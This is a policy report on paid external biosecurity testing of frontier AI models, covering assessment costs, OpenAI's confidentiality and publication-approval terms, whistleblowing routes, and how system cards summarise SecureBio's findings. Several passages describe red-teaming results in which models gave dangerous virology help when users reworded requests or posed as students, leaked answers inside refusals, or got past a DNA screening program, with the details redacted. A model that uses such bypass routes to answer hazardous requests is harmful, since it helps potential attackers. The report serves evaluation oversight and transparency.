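Most of the British contracts set a fixed fee for a defined job. The supplier normally keeps any savings and pays for any overrun, although DSIT agreed to pay Signature Science more when its job grew. A supplier that has never tested a particular kind of model will probably charge extra to cover surprises, such as having to repeat tasks because the model refused them.

US Department of Energy rules generally require the department's national laboratories to recover their full costs from outside clients, so a developer that hired one would pay for staff time, overheads and equipment. Los Alamos, however, paid for its own study with OpenAI.

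Licensing works best for tests the supplier already owns. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, a supplier may reuse what it makes under the contract for research and teaching but not commercially. A firm that built a new benchmark on those terms couldn't spread the cost over other customers, so it would have to charge OpenAI for all of it.

OpenAI also pays in API credits, which let an assessor use its models without charge. Their value depends on the test. SecureBio collected at least 3,220 answers when it ran the virology test on GPT-5.5. If each answer used 5,000 tokens (the fragments of text that developers bill for) at $30 per million tokens, the run would cost about $480. Long agentic tasks cost much more. Credits can't cover salaries, which are an assessor's largest expense, so an assessor paid only in credits would need another source of money.

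When an assessor declines a fee, its donors, its government or its own staff bear the cost.

### Estimating the cost of a trial

The figures below are this report's own calculations of what a developer might pay for the two most common jobs, a written planning trial and a quick assessment before release. They are in dollars, assume an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, and leave out the developer's staff time. They also assume that a specialist's day costs $1,000 in the low case and $2,500 in the high case, including overheads.

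The trial has ten participants, five with a model and five with only the internet. Each spends two eight-hour days writing a plan. That makes 160 hours in total, priced at the hourly cost derived from Prolific's contract.

| Planning trial | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, at $85 or $340 an hour | $13,600 | $54,400 |
| Writing the task and rubric, 10 or 40 days | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Marking, half a day or two days per plan | $5,000 | $50,000 |
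| Management, security and analysis, 10 or 30 days | $10,000 | $75,000 |
| Total | $38,600 | $279,400 |

The high total is close to the roughly $273,000 that Imperial charges for a laboratory trial, so it may be too high for a written exercise. Participants account for about a third of the cost in the low case and a fifth in the high case. Much of the rest is design and management, which a developer pays for whether it recruits ten people or thirty.

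A larger trial is therefore better value. Determining whether Claude Opus 4 was below Anthropic's 2.8× threshold would have taken roughly 120 people in each of two groups. With the same fixed costs, a trial with 240 participants would cost about $470,000 to $2.7 million. Management costs would rise somewhat, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

Specialists' time is a harder constraint than money. Marking 240 plans would take one person 120 working days in the low case and 480, or about two years, in the high case. A developer could hire more markers, but each would have to know how to judge a bioweapons plan and would learn something dangerous from the best plans. Cost looks like the weakest of the reasons OpenAI gave for stopping at 100 people in its 2024 study.

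### Estimating the cost of an assessment

The second estimate is based on SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5, which took six working days and about 22 hours of open questioning by scientists. It assumes the supplier already has its benchmarks. The high case allows for more preparation and charges the developer a tenth of the cost of building a set of tests. The estimate puts the full cost at £400,000, the amount DSIT paid Deloitte.

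| One-week pre-release assessment | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up and running benchmarks, 10 or 40 days | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Expert questioning, 3 or 10 days | $3,000 | $25,000 |
| Writing and checking the report, 5 or 20 days | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Use of the model, free or paid | $0 | $20,000 |
| Share of the cost of building the tests | $0 | $52,000 |
| Total | $18,000 | $247,000 |

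As a check, an assessment at Ginkgo's and FutureHouse's weekly prices would cost $150,000 to $180,000 if a week of access needs about four weeks of the supplier's time, including preparation and writing up. Most assessments probably cost more than the low estimate, which applies only if the team is small, the experts are cheap, the model is free to use and somebody else has already paid for the tests.

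The last of those conditions is quite realistic for SecureBio. Grants have helped pay for its staff and for human scores on its tests, so it could charge developers only for the extra work each assessment involves. That would make assessments cheaper to commission, but charities would in effect be subsidising some of the world's richest companies.

On these assumptions, SecureBio's four assessments for OpenAI in 2026 would bring in between $72,000 and about $1 million. Open Philanthropy's general grant came to about $1.3 million a year.

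## What the contracts keep secret

In November 2025, OpenAI ended its post on external testing with what it called "illustrative excerpts" from its agreements with organisations that assess models before release.

The passages appear to come from more than one agreement. Two concern a "Supplier" that performs "Services". The other concerns a "Researcher" or "Receiving Party", and it opens by limiting "the foregoing", an earlier clause that OpenAI left out. OpenAI doesn't say which organisations signed each version, so it's unclear which wording, if either, binds SecureBio. Below, "supplier terms" refers to the two Supplier passages and "researcher terms" to the other.

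### The supplier terms

Confidential information includes anything the supplier learns about OpenAI's business, finances, products, technology or research while doing the job. It also covers OpenAI's customers and suppliers, which may help explain why it's hard to find out which firms work for the company. "The terms and conditions of this Agreement" are confidential too, which would include the price and the secrecy rules.

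The "Supplier Work Product" is also confidential. OpenAI didn't publish a definition, but the phrase presumably covers whatever the supplier makes or discovers in the job, such as scores, notes, transcripts and the final report. A non-disclosure agreement usually protects what one party tells the other, but under this term a supplier's own discovery about a model becomes OpenAI's secret, even if nobody at OpenAI knew of it before reading the report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how evaluators could work inside developers, warns that too much control by the developer over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence, or at least its credibility.

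The supplier must hold all of this "in strict confidence" and use it only to do OpenAI's work. The exceptions are information that is public through no fault of the supplier, that the supplier can show it already had, or that it rightfully got from someone else. The excerpt has no exception for information the supplier later works out independently, and no end date for the secrecy.

These passages protect only OpenAI. A supplier with valuable test questions needs a separate clause to protect them. SecureBio evidently has one, since its contracts ban developers from training on its tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that evaluators could ask it not to retain their queries, though this isn't always technically possible before release.

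In return, the supplier may use its work product non-commercially for research, academic publication and teaching, provided it does not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's prior written agreement. The supplier also needs OpenAI's written approval before "any publication or disclosure", a phrase broad enough to include a conference talk or a private briefing for another evaluator.

Taken literally, these conditions let the supplier publish only what OpenAI permits, because all the supplier's work product is confidential and the right to publish doesn't cover disclosing confidential information. OpenAI may have meant something narrower, since the passage on publication has its own description of confidential information, which mentions only work product "created or discovered through use of" a non-public model. But that description begins "includes without limitation", so it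 probably adds to the longer definition rather than replacing it. The approval requirement applies under either reading.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for "both confidentiality and factual accuracy", but the clause gives no grounds for refusal, no deadline and no right of appeal. Contracts often limit this kind of power by saying that approval is "not to be unreasonably withheld", as Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) does for Anthropic's approval of a contractor's choice of lawyer. OpenAI's full contracts may have a similar limit in a part it didn't publish. Suppliers could ask for one, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily and have a lot of leverage over the terms.

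The definition of a non-public model covers models, "including versions and snapshots", that OpenAI hasn't released to the general public by the supplier's "proposed publication date". A model that was unreleased during testing therefore stops being non-public if OpenAI releases it before that date. This could help suppliers, because most models they test are public within weeks. But the public usually gets a later snapshot than the one the supplier tested, and on a strict reading the tested snapshot stays non-public forever. It's also unclear whether a model counts as released when only selected customers can use it.

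### The researcher terms

The researcher terms give the outside party more freedom. Its duty to keep information secret ends two years after OpenAI discloses it, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets.

A non-commercial research publication can also include, without OpenAI's approval, any results from a version of the technology that OpenAI has made generally available. Results from any other version still need written approval. OpenAI described the same division to the Future of Life Institute, saying that evaluators are free to publish what they find in a deployed model, but that results from testing before release "are under NDA / require prior approval".

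Information that the outside party develops independently is exempt, provided the people who develop it have had no access to OpenAI's confidential information. If a law or a court requires disclosure, the outside party may comply, but it must try to keep the disclosure narrow and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

### Two findings and three dates

Suppose OpenAI launches a model on 15 March 2027. Two weeks earlier, a supplier testing a checkpoint finds that the model gives detailed help with a dangerous virology problem if the user poses as a student. It also finds that a helpful-only version, which OpenAI never releases, can plan an experiment that its scientists had thought no model could plan. It reports both problems to OpenAI. The table shows what the supplier could then tell the public.

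| Date | Finding | Supplier terms | Researcher terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch day | Checkpoint | Only what OpenAI approves | Only what OpenAI approves, but it may test the released model and publish that |
| Launch day | Helpful-only version | Only what OpenAI approves | Only what OpenAI approves |
| One year later | Both | No change | No change |
| After two years | Both | No change | It may disclose anything that isn't a trade secret |

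Under the researcher terms, the supplier can get round this restriction by testing the released model. If the model still helps the pretend student, the supplier can publish that on launch day. If OpenAI has fixed the problem, the supplier can report that the released model refuses, but not that an earlier version helped.

The supplier terms are less clear. A new test outside the paid job probably isn't "work product". But the supplier knows what to look for only because of the paid job, and it has promised not to use confidential information "in any way, commercially or otherwise", except to work for OpenAI. A cautious lawyer would tell the supplier to ask OpenAI first. Giving the new test to colleagues who never saw the checkpoint might help, but the terms don't expressly protect that arrangement, and a small nonprofit may have nobody else who knows enough virology.

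A year after launch, the supplier could say more only if the information had become public some other way. If OpenAI mentioned the pretend-student problem in its system card, the supplier could repeat what the card disclosed but couldn't safely add how often the trick worked. It might not even be free to say that OpenAI had refused permission to publish, since that would reveal something about both the findings and the contract. Readers couldn't tell whether the supplier had nothing to report or was barred from publishing its results.

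The two-year limit is hard to apply because it runs from disclosure, and the supplier discovered these problems rather than learning of them from OpenAI. A sensible reading is that OpenAI disclosed each of the model's answers when the model gave it, so the secrecy would end in early March 2029.

The supplier would then have to decide whether either finding was a trade secret, which is roughly information that is commercially valuable because rivals don't have it. OpenAI's method of making the helpful-only version almost certainly qualifies. The fact that this version could plan a particular experiment probably doesn't, although OpenAI could argue that rivals would learn from it what OpenAI's training methods can achieve.

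At the rate SecureBio tested OpenAI's models in 2026, it would test about a dozen more in two years, so the warning would be mostly out of date by then.

### Trade secrets, dangerous information and embarrassment

A developer could want secrecy to protect trade secrets, keep dangerous information from attackers, or protect its reputation. The published clauses serve some of these purposes much better than others.

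The confidentiality terms are best suited to trade secrets. The long list of business and technical information, the special treatment of unreleased models and the exception to the two-year limit all make sense as protection against rivals. Without these terms, OpenAI would probably give evaluators less access, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* accepts that agreed restrictions can make developers more comfortable sharing sensitive systems. OpenAI also sees a public interest in protecting its trade secrets, and cited its technology's implications for American national security when it explained why current and former employees may not reveal them.

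The confidentiality clauses are poorly suited to information hazards. If a checkpoint writes out a workable method for making a virus more dangerous, the duty to keep it secret under the researcher terms ends after two years unless it is a trade secret, and a laboratory method isn't an obvious trade secret of an AI company. If the released model gives the same answer, the outside party could disclose it immediately. The method would be equally dangerous to the public whenever it was disclosed. In practice, the safeguards are the supplier's own judgement (SecureBio has its own redaction rules) and OpenAI's power to refuse approval for work on unreleased versions.

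Secrecy in nuclear risk testing is designed around the hazard. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, tests Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's own account, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the agency gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance". The agency, which understands the danger, keeps the details, while Anthropic learns what it needs to build safeguards.

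OpenAI doesn't list reputation among its reasons for review, and the excerpts contain no promise not to criticise the company. But OpenAI can use the approval clause to block criticism. For example, a supplier would need permission to publish the sentence "the model's refusals failed in a third of our attempts" because it is work product, even though it contains no training method or laboratory protocol. Nothing in the excerpts would stop OpenAI from refusing because the sentence was embarrassing. The excerpts contain no evidence that OpenAI has done so, and it has approved several outside reports. Still, a contract could limit refusals to the two grounds OpenAI gives publicly.

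The secrecy of the contract's own terms is the hardest to justify. It may help OpenAI bargain with the next supplier, but disclosing a fee or a publication rule wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

### What other developers have published

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models grades developers on how open they are. One test is whether a developer discloses its outside evaluators, the terms they work under and any payments. Anthropic scored zero on that test because it named its evaluators but did not disclose their terms. The center found that OpenAI's disclosures for its o3 model also lacked terms and payments. The center's example of an adequate answer is only three sentences long.

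Anthropic has published two standard contracts, though nothing shows that either governs its biological evaluators. Under the one for companies, the *Inbound Services Agreement*, Anthropic owns everything the contractor creates and treats both that work and the finished deliverables as its own confidential information. The contractor may use them only to do the job and has no right to publish, even for research. Its duty of secrecy continues indefinitely after the contract ends. It also can't name Anthropic as a customer. In the worked example, a supplier on these terms would need Anthropic's permission on all three dates.

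The terms also protect the contractor, whose existing material, such as a question set, remains its own confidential information. However, if the contractor builds that material into a deliverable, Anthropic gets a permanent licence to use it, so a benchmark supplier would want to change this clause. The parties can override the standard terms in the document for each job, and an evaluator with any bargaining power presumably would. Anthropic has linked the agreement to the platforms that supply its data workers, so the agreement may have covered SepalAI and Mercor, which recruited participants for the 2025 bioweapons trial.

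Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026) is for individuals, and could suit a virologist hired for a few days of red-teaming. Its definition of confidential information covers what Anthropic discloses but does not add the consultant's own work, although Anthropic owns any discoveries made in the job. The duty of confidentiality ends five years after the agreement takes effect. The agreement also bars consultants from doing similar work for rival frontier developers while it lasts and for up to six months afterwards.

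xAI said in 2025 that it had commissioned no outside testing, so it had no such terms to disclose. No terms for Google DeepMind's or Meta's biological testers have been found, though some may be public.

Newer arrangements may need different contracts. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embedding independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, and that there is already tension over publishing the evaluators' findings.

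### Warning a government

A supplier worried about a model two weeks before its launch may care more about reaching an official who can intervene than about publishing. Neither set of OpenAI excerpts includes a right to warn officials voluntarily. The researcher terms allow disclosures "required by law or court order", which helps only if an authority already knows enough to demand the information.

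OpenAI's internal rules are much more permissive. In its January 2026 Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) tells personnel they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without notifying the company first. The policy defines personnel to include "anyone else providing services to OpenAI", so it appears to cover an outside evaluator's staff. Its examples of safety concerns include new risks from a model's capabilities and weak protection against known misuse, which would fit both findings in the worked example.

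The policy is encouraging, but a supplier would still have some questions for its lawyer:

- Does it override a signed contract? OpenAI doesn't address this in the policy or the excerpts.
- Does it protect the organisation as well as its staff? OpenAI bans retaliation, but its examples are mostly about employment, such as dismissal and demotion. A supplier is more likely to suffer by not getting the next contract, and it would struggle to prove why.
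- Which authorities count? OpenAI lists law enforcement, regulators, Congress and other bodies that enforce laws or have legal authority to receive reports. California's attorney general qualifies, and runs a hotline that takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. CAISI is better placed to judge a virology finding, but it tests models and doesn't enforce laws, so it may not qualify.

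OpenAI's supplier code of conduct, updated in October 2026, forbids suppliers to prevent or discourage anyone from reporting concerns to a government authority (OpenAI, 2026). A virologist at an evaluation firm could therefore cite the code if a manager told her not to report a concern. The code supplements the supplier's contract rather than replacing it, so it's unclear whether it lets the firm itself report concerns.

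European suppliers may also be protected if they go to the press. OpenAI extends its policy to contractors and suppliers where EU whistleblower law requires it, and that law can protect people who go public, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. Elsewhere, OpenAI's policy protects reports to the authorities but contains no right to go public.

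Whistleblower law generally wasn't designed for a supplier that finds a dangerous capability in a model. The core example in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI, is an employee who reports an employer's violation of the law to the government. The usual remedies are compensation or getting the job back. Suppliers aren't employees, so they can't be given a job back, and a developer whose model is alarmingly good at virology may not be breaking any law.

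Anthropic's two contracts, like OpenAI's excerpts, contain no confidentiality exception for a voluntary warning. Contractors may disclose confidential information when the law compels them, and must normally give Anthropic notice. Consultants must also follow a vendor code of conduct, which might contain such an exception, but the published agreement has only the words "link to be added" where the code's address should be.

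Anthropic also has a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, says evaluation organisations can apparently use it. This reporting policy is a channel for reporting problems within Anthropic, so it doesn't settle whether an evaluator may go to a government.

xAI has no public whistleblowing policy, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records. The company told the institute that its employees can take "imminent threats to public safety" to government agencies, but its statement doesn't mention suppliers.

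## Who decides what is published

OpenAI's published contract terms let it approve or refuse what an evaluator writes about an unreleased model. They don't show how often it uses that power, or for what. Developers' survey answers are better evidence, as are the few assessments that both the developer and the evaluator have described publicly.

### Where each developer stands

The Future of Life Institute asks companies what happened to the findings of outside evaluators who tested their models before release. Companies can tick several answers. Ranked from most control by the developer to least, the main ones are:

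- The findings stay inside the company.
- The developer publishes its own summary of them.
- The developer publishes the evaluator's report, or parts of it, after reviewing and perhaps redacting it.
- The evaluator publishes its own report after the developer has reviewed and perhaps redacted it.
- The evaluator publishes without the developer's approval once the model is out.

The table shows which answers each company ticked.

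| Arrangement | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 | Google DeepMind, 2026 | Zhipu AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings stay internal | – | Ticked | – | – | – |
| Developer summarises | Ticked | Ticked | Ticked | Ticked | – |
| Developer publishes report after review | Ticked | Ticked | – | – | Ticked |
| Evaluator publishes after review | Ticked | Ticked | Ticked | – | Ticked |
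| Evaluator publishes freely | Deployed model only | Deployed model only | – | – | Ticked |

OpenAI uses the whole range, but allows free publication only for tests of the deployed model. In both years it told the Future of Life Institute that it has the "final say" over what goes into its system cards. It also shows evaluators any summary it plans to publish, and in 2026 it added that it does this to check factual accuracy.

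In 2026 OpenAI also said for the first time that some findings remain internal. It said some evaluators prefer this, and gave testing by the American and British government institutes as an example. OpenAI may have answered more fully than before without changing its practice, because both institutes had already tested its o3 model when the company filled in the 2025 survey.

The public learned very little from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) tests of GPT-5.5. CAISI tested the model on scenarios relevant to national security, using a checkpoint that refused less often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the result in one sentence, which reports no "broad increase" in dangerous biological capabilities over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. The finding is fairly reassuring, since GPT-5 was eight months old by then. But it doesn't rule out a large increase in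 one narrow area, and outsiders don't know which areas CAISI tested.

Google DeepMind keeps more control than OpenAI over what paid evaluators can say. It publishes high-level summaries, has the final say over them, and ticked no option on the questionnaire that lets an evaluator publish. According to the institute's layout of the answers, Anthropic summarises findings but also lets evaluators publish after review. Meta appears to have left the question blank, although it named four outside firms that helped with biology.

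Zhipu AI gave the most generous answers and was the only company in the table to promise to reprint an independent report without redactions, but it wouldn't name its evaluators. xAI can't be placed on the scale because it reported no outside testing in 2025 and didn't answer the 2026 survey.

It is reasonable for a developer to have the final say over its own system card, since the company has to answer for the contents. This becomes a problem when the card is the only account of the evaluator's work, so it matters whether the evaluator can also publish its findings.

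### SecureBio's rules

SecureBio has published rules for its assessments. They build on AEF-1, a standard it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Under these rules, SecureBio controls the analysis, interpretation and wording of its public reports. A developer sees each report before publication and can point out confidential business information, which SecureBio then redacts. But developers have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". SecureBio must state whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

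OpenAI's published contract terms contain no such limit. Suppose SecureBio finds something embarrassing in an unreleased checkpoint and OpenAI asks it to delete the passage. SecureBio's rules require it to refuse, which would prevent a misleading report from appearing under its name. But if SecureBio signed the published terms, OpenAI could then withhold approval for the whole report, and SecureBio would probably publish nothing.

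Both sets of rules can hold if SecureBio has negotiated a better contract. They can also hold if OpenAI has never objected to an unfavourable finding, which would mean SecureBio's rule is still untested.

SecureBio also has some discretion over what it publishes. It publishes its own report or statement "where public disclosure is appropriate" and plans to keep doing so "when necessary and helpful". It doesn't appear to have published a separate report on GPT-6 Astra. It may have chosen not to, OpenAI may have refused, or there may not have been enough time. SecureBio's rules don't require it to explain.

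METR is more open about the developer's role. It states at the top of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval" because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. A communications team usually looks after a company's public image, so its involvement suggests that the review may have covered more than confidentiality.

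METR made no changes to "conclusions, takeaways or tone" as a result of an earlier OpenAI review, according to a statement that OpenAI quoted in the 2026 survey. Neither SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report nor its post summarising the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment includes a similar statement, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI asked for changes.

### What would show who prevails

The most direct evidence of who decides what is published would be SecureBio's contract, or a log of every change OpenAI requested and how SecureBio responded. OpenAI kept a similar log of the outside reviewers' recommendations on gpt-oss.

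Without a log, the next best evidence is an unfavourable finding about an unreleased model in the evaluator's own report. Under the rules OpenAI describes, the company must have approved that finding for publication. An unfavourable finding about a released model is much weaker evidence, because evaluators can publish those without approval.

### GPT-5.5: two accounts of the same week

OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 card on 23 April 2026, two weeks after SecureBio's access ended. SecureBio's report gives the dates of testing but not its own publication date. It was probably published by early June, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, because OpenAI's answers to the institute's survey cite SecureBio as an evaluator that had published independently. The table compares the two accounts.

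| Subject | SecureBio's report | OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| Four knowledge tests | A score for each, with refusal rates | Best or among the best models; no scores |
| Comparison with human experts | Above the experts on every test, with one minor exception | Above all expert scores |
| ABC-Bench (computer-based design and laboratory work) | Strong, but no records | Same |
| ABLE (protein design) | Level with leading models after correcting for refusals, which limited the analysis | Same |
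| Refusals that still contained useful answers | Found in both agentic tests and in conversation | Not mentioned |
| Effect of rewording a request | Sometimes weakened refusals | Not mentioned |
| Caution compared with GPT-5.4 | "Consistent with" it | "Stronger guardrails" |
| Resistance to determined jailbreakers | Not systematically tested, so uncertain | Same |
| Possible help to expert attackers | "A critical biosecurity consideration" | Same words |

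In its system card, OpenAI kept SecureBio's most serious conclusion, that the model might help experts plan something sophisticated, almost word for word. Much of the card's wording closely matches the summary at the top of SecureBio's report, so it looks more like an agreed excerpt than an attempt to rewrite the findings.

The differences mostly concern refusals. SecureBio wrote in its summary that the model consistently recognised high-risk prompts and refused detailed practical help, but warned in the next sentence that rewording a prompt could weaken the refusals. OpenAI printed the first sentence but left out the warning. It also left out the finding that the model sometimes refused a task and then completed part of it anyway. Someone who read only the card would probably think the refusals were more reliable than SecureBio found.

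OpenAI's phrase "stronger guardrails" is harder to explain. SecureBio wrote that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 redirected risky questions in similar ways, and that differences in their safeguards made a direct comparison difficult. SecureBio's refusal rates don't support OpenAI's wording either. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 0.1%. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% and GPT-5.5 refused 4.9%. SecureBio may have tested GPT-5.4 with its filters on, which would make it look more cautious than the model alone, so these figures don't show that GPT-5.5's guardrails were weaker.

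There may be an innocent explanation. OpenAI could have worked from an earlier draft or from findings that SecureBio didn't publish. If SecureBio followed its usual practice, it saw the sentence before the card came out and had a chance to object. Still, the card's wording is more flattering to OpenAI than that of SecureBio's report.

The report shows that OpenAI doesn't use its approval power to block all criticism. The faulty refusals occurred in unreleased checkpoints, so OpenAI must have allowed SecureBio to describe them, unless SecureBio's contract gives it unusual freedom to publish. But the criticism was fairly mild, because SecureBio judged the refusals "relatively robust" overall. The public record could look the same whether a company blocked only the worst findings or none at all.

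OpenAI wrote that the checkpoints SecureBio tested differed slightly from the released model, and that SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on the released version. SecureBio's summary of results doesn't mention this. The rerun might explain the higher World Class Bio score that OpenAI gave for GPT-5.5 in July.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: what came out, and when

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on 26 June, when OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the US government's request. The full card followed on 9 July. SecureBio's own summary includes a test of the version the partners received, so SecureBio must have published it after 26 June.

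The order of publication affects what people read first. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a news article about the preview, reported a World Class Bio score of 68.3% from SecureBio's "independent tests". SecureBio rounds this score to 68% in its post, while OpenAI gives 68.3% in its full card, so the article probably got SecureBio's result from OpenAI.

| Subject | SecureBio's summary | OpenAI's account of SecureBio's work, 9 July |
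|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | Records on three of four; above every human expert | All four scores; records on "several"; no comparison with experts |
| ReproBAIT (rebuilding published AI tools) | 82%; equal to or slightly above every other model | 85% for the helpful-only version; 82% for GPT-5.5 |
| ABLE (protein design) | Best on every task it attempted; refused high-level planning | Not mentioned |
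| DNA screening task | Helpful-only version set a record; launch candidate refused | Record mentioned; refusal not mentioned |
| Questioning by experts | "Meaningful expert uplift"; occasional hazardous information | "Substantial uplift to some actors"; hazardous information not mentioned |
| Refusal of high-risk prompts after limited release | 66%, against over 90% for the best models | Not mentioned |

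OpenAI disclosed more about scores than it had in April. It called the model's usefulness to experts "substantial", a stronger word than the "meaningful" in SecureBio's summary. It also left out a finding in its own favour, that the launch candidate refused the screening task outright. These choices are hard to explain as simply an effort to make the model look safe.

The two comparisons suggest that OpenAI reports SecureBio's findings about what a model can do more fully than those about how well the safeguards work. This may be partly because OpenAI reports its own safeguard tests in a separate part of each card. It could also have a commercial reason. High biology scores make a model attractive to scientists, and publishing them does OpenAI little harm because it already applies its stricter safeguards to its leading models. It would be more awkward to report that the safeguards let risky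 requests through.

The 66% figure is the clearest example. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, almost every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and even the most cautious answered 75%, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 99% is not unusual. It differs from the best models because it also answered more of the dangerous prompts.

Even so, the publication of that figure is weak evidence about OpenAI's approval power. SecureBio tested the version that partners were already using, and that limited release may or may not count as deployment. SecureBio may have been free to publish the figure, or OpenAI may have approved it even though it was unflattering.

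SecureBio may have finished the test too late for the July card. But OpenAI can update a card after publication, and on 3 August it added new results on prompt injection (attacks hidden in material that a model reads) to the GPT-5.6 card.

### When there is only the developer's summary

The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 warns that the model increased the risk in parts of the process of acquiring a bioweapon. Deloitte doesn't appear to have published its own account of the red-teaming behind this warning, so there is nothing to compare the card with.

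Anthropic deserves some credit for including such an unfavourable finding. But readers can't tell which parts of the process Deloitte meant, what it compared Opus 4 with, or whether it attached any conditions to its judgement. And nobody outside the two companies would know if Anthropic had changed Deloitte's wording. The difference between "consistent with" and "stronger guardrails" came to light only because SecureBio published its own report.

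Anthropic didn't name the experts who red-teamed Claude Opus 4.7, so a journalist who doubted its summary wouldn't know whom to call. A journalist who doubted Google DeepMind's summaries would have the same problem.

### What should stay private

Some findings shouldn't be public even if the developer is willing to publish them. SecureBio withholds material that is an information hazard, whether or not it makes the developer look bad. To decide what qualifies, it checks whether the material falls within the topics that its BioTIER benchmark recommends models refuse, consults people from academia, civil society and government, or does both.

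Evaluators can often leave out hazardous details and still report the finding. In its GPT-5.5 report, SecureBio quotes a response in which the model says it can't recommend a protein-design tool for a dangerous purpose, then names several suitable tools. SecureBio replaced the purpose and the names of the tools with descriptions in square brackets, so readers can see that the refusal gave away the answer without learning what it was. SecureBio's GPT-5.6 Sol summary reports that the model found a known way past a commercial DNA screening program, but doesn't identify the method or the program.

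It is harder to decide whether to publish safeguard failures. Publishing the 66% figure seems right, even though attackers can learn from it that GPT-5.6 Sol is more likely to answer dangerous questions than the best-protected models. An attacker with access could find that out by asking it a few questions, while the public and most regulators have no easy way to measure it. Publishing the prompts that worked would help attackers much more and inform everyone else very little.

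In *What information should AI evaluators share?* (published by ISED, the country's industry department), Canada's AI safety institute advises evaluators to be as transparent as possible by default, but to withhold dangerous datasets, insights from adversarial testing that could help attackers, and test questions that might leak into training data. If a dataset is too dangerous to share, the evaluator should explain how it was made and checked, and perhaps provide invented examples.

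ISED also recommends giving different amounts of detail to different audiences. For the DNA screening result, the public could learn that the model got past one screening program in most attempts. Governments could learn which program and how. OpenAI could have the full transcripts to train the model to refuse. The screening program's maker doesn't clearly fit any of ISED's groups, although it may be best placed to fix the weakness. SecureBio doesn't say in its summary whether anyone told the maker.

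At a minimum, ISED wants evaluators to disclose:

- what the test is for and which uses of the model it covers;
- how they ran it;
- which version of the model they tested, and with what settings;
- the uncertainty and limitations of the results;
- any conflicts of interest.

SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report does well on the first three. It describes each test, the number of repeated runs, the software tools and the two checkpoints. OpenAI's summary of the work gives the access dates and states that the filters were off, but includes little else about the method. On conflicts of interest, SecureBio's rules require every public report to disclose whether the developer paid, but the GPT-5.5 report has no such statement. The rules page cites the later GPT-5.6 Sol assessment, so at least the current version of the page is newer than the report.

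Both organisations could say more about uncertainty. ISED recommends a confidence interval that shows how a score might change with a different set of similar questions. In its example, a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. SecureBio's margins are much narrower, probably because they don't account for the choice of questions.

The interval matters most for World Class Bio, which has only 96 questions. OpenAI and SecureBio both highlighted a gain of about nine points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. If each answer is marked right or wrong, each score has a margin of error of nine or ten points, so the two intervals overlap. The comparison is more reliable than the overlap suggests, because both models answered the same questions. OpenAI's card gave SecureBio's scores without margins or the number of questions, so readers couldn't work out how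 uncertain the gain was.

ISED doesn't ask evaluators to state whether the developer reviewed or approved the report. METR did so in two sentences, without revealing anything confidential.

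## Dependence on a few repeat customers

OpenAI doesn't let an evaluator's payment depend on the findings, and SecureBio says it never accepts work on such terms. But these rules cover only the current job. The developer still chooses who tests its next model, how many days they get and whether they can use a helpful-only version. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back therefore has a reason to soften its report, even if nobody at the developer has ever hinted that it should.

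### What a blunt report could cost

Suppose a supplier could describe the same findings bluntly or mildly, and could defend either version. A simple model gives the expected cost of choosing the blunt one:

expected loss = *p* × *R* / (1 − *d*)

Here *p* is the added chance of losing the client and *R* is the yearly income from that client. The carry-over factor, *d*, is the share of one year's income that the supplier would otherwise expect from the client the next year. If *d* is 0.8, the supplier expects 80% of *R* next year and 64% the year after. The series *R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* + … adds up to *R* / (1 − *d*).

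In an invented example, a nonprofit earns $3 million a year, including $600,000 from one developer. With *d* at 0.8, that client is worth $3 million in present and future income. If a blunt report raises the chance of losing the client by five percentage points, the expected loss is $150,000. On the earlier rough estimate, a one-week assessment might cost $18,000 to $247,000, so the expected loss could be about as much as the nonprofit was paid for the job.

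The table varies the example. Every figure in it is invented.

| Supplier | *p* | Expected loss | Share of its yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, hired year by year | 5% | $150,000 | 5% |
| Same nonprofit, first three years' income guaranteed | 5% | $76,800 | 2.6% |
| Same nonprofit, if the developer could hardly refuse it access | 1% | $30,000 | 1% |
| Consultancy with $20 billion a year and the same client | 5% | $150,000 | Under 0.001% |

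A three-year guarantee roughly halves the loss because it removes the first three years from the series, but the protection shrinks as renewal approaches.

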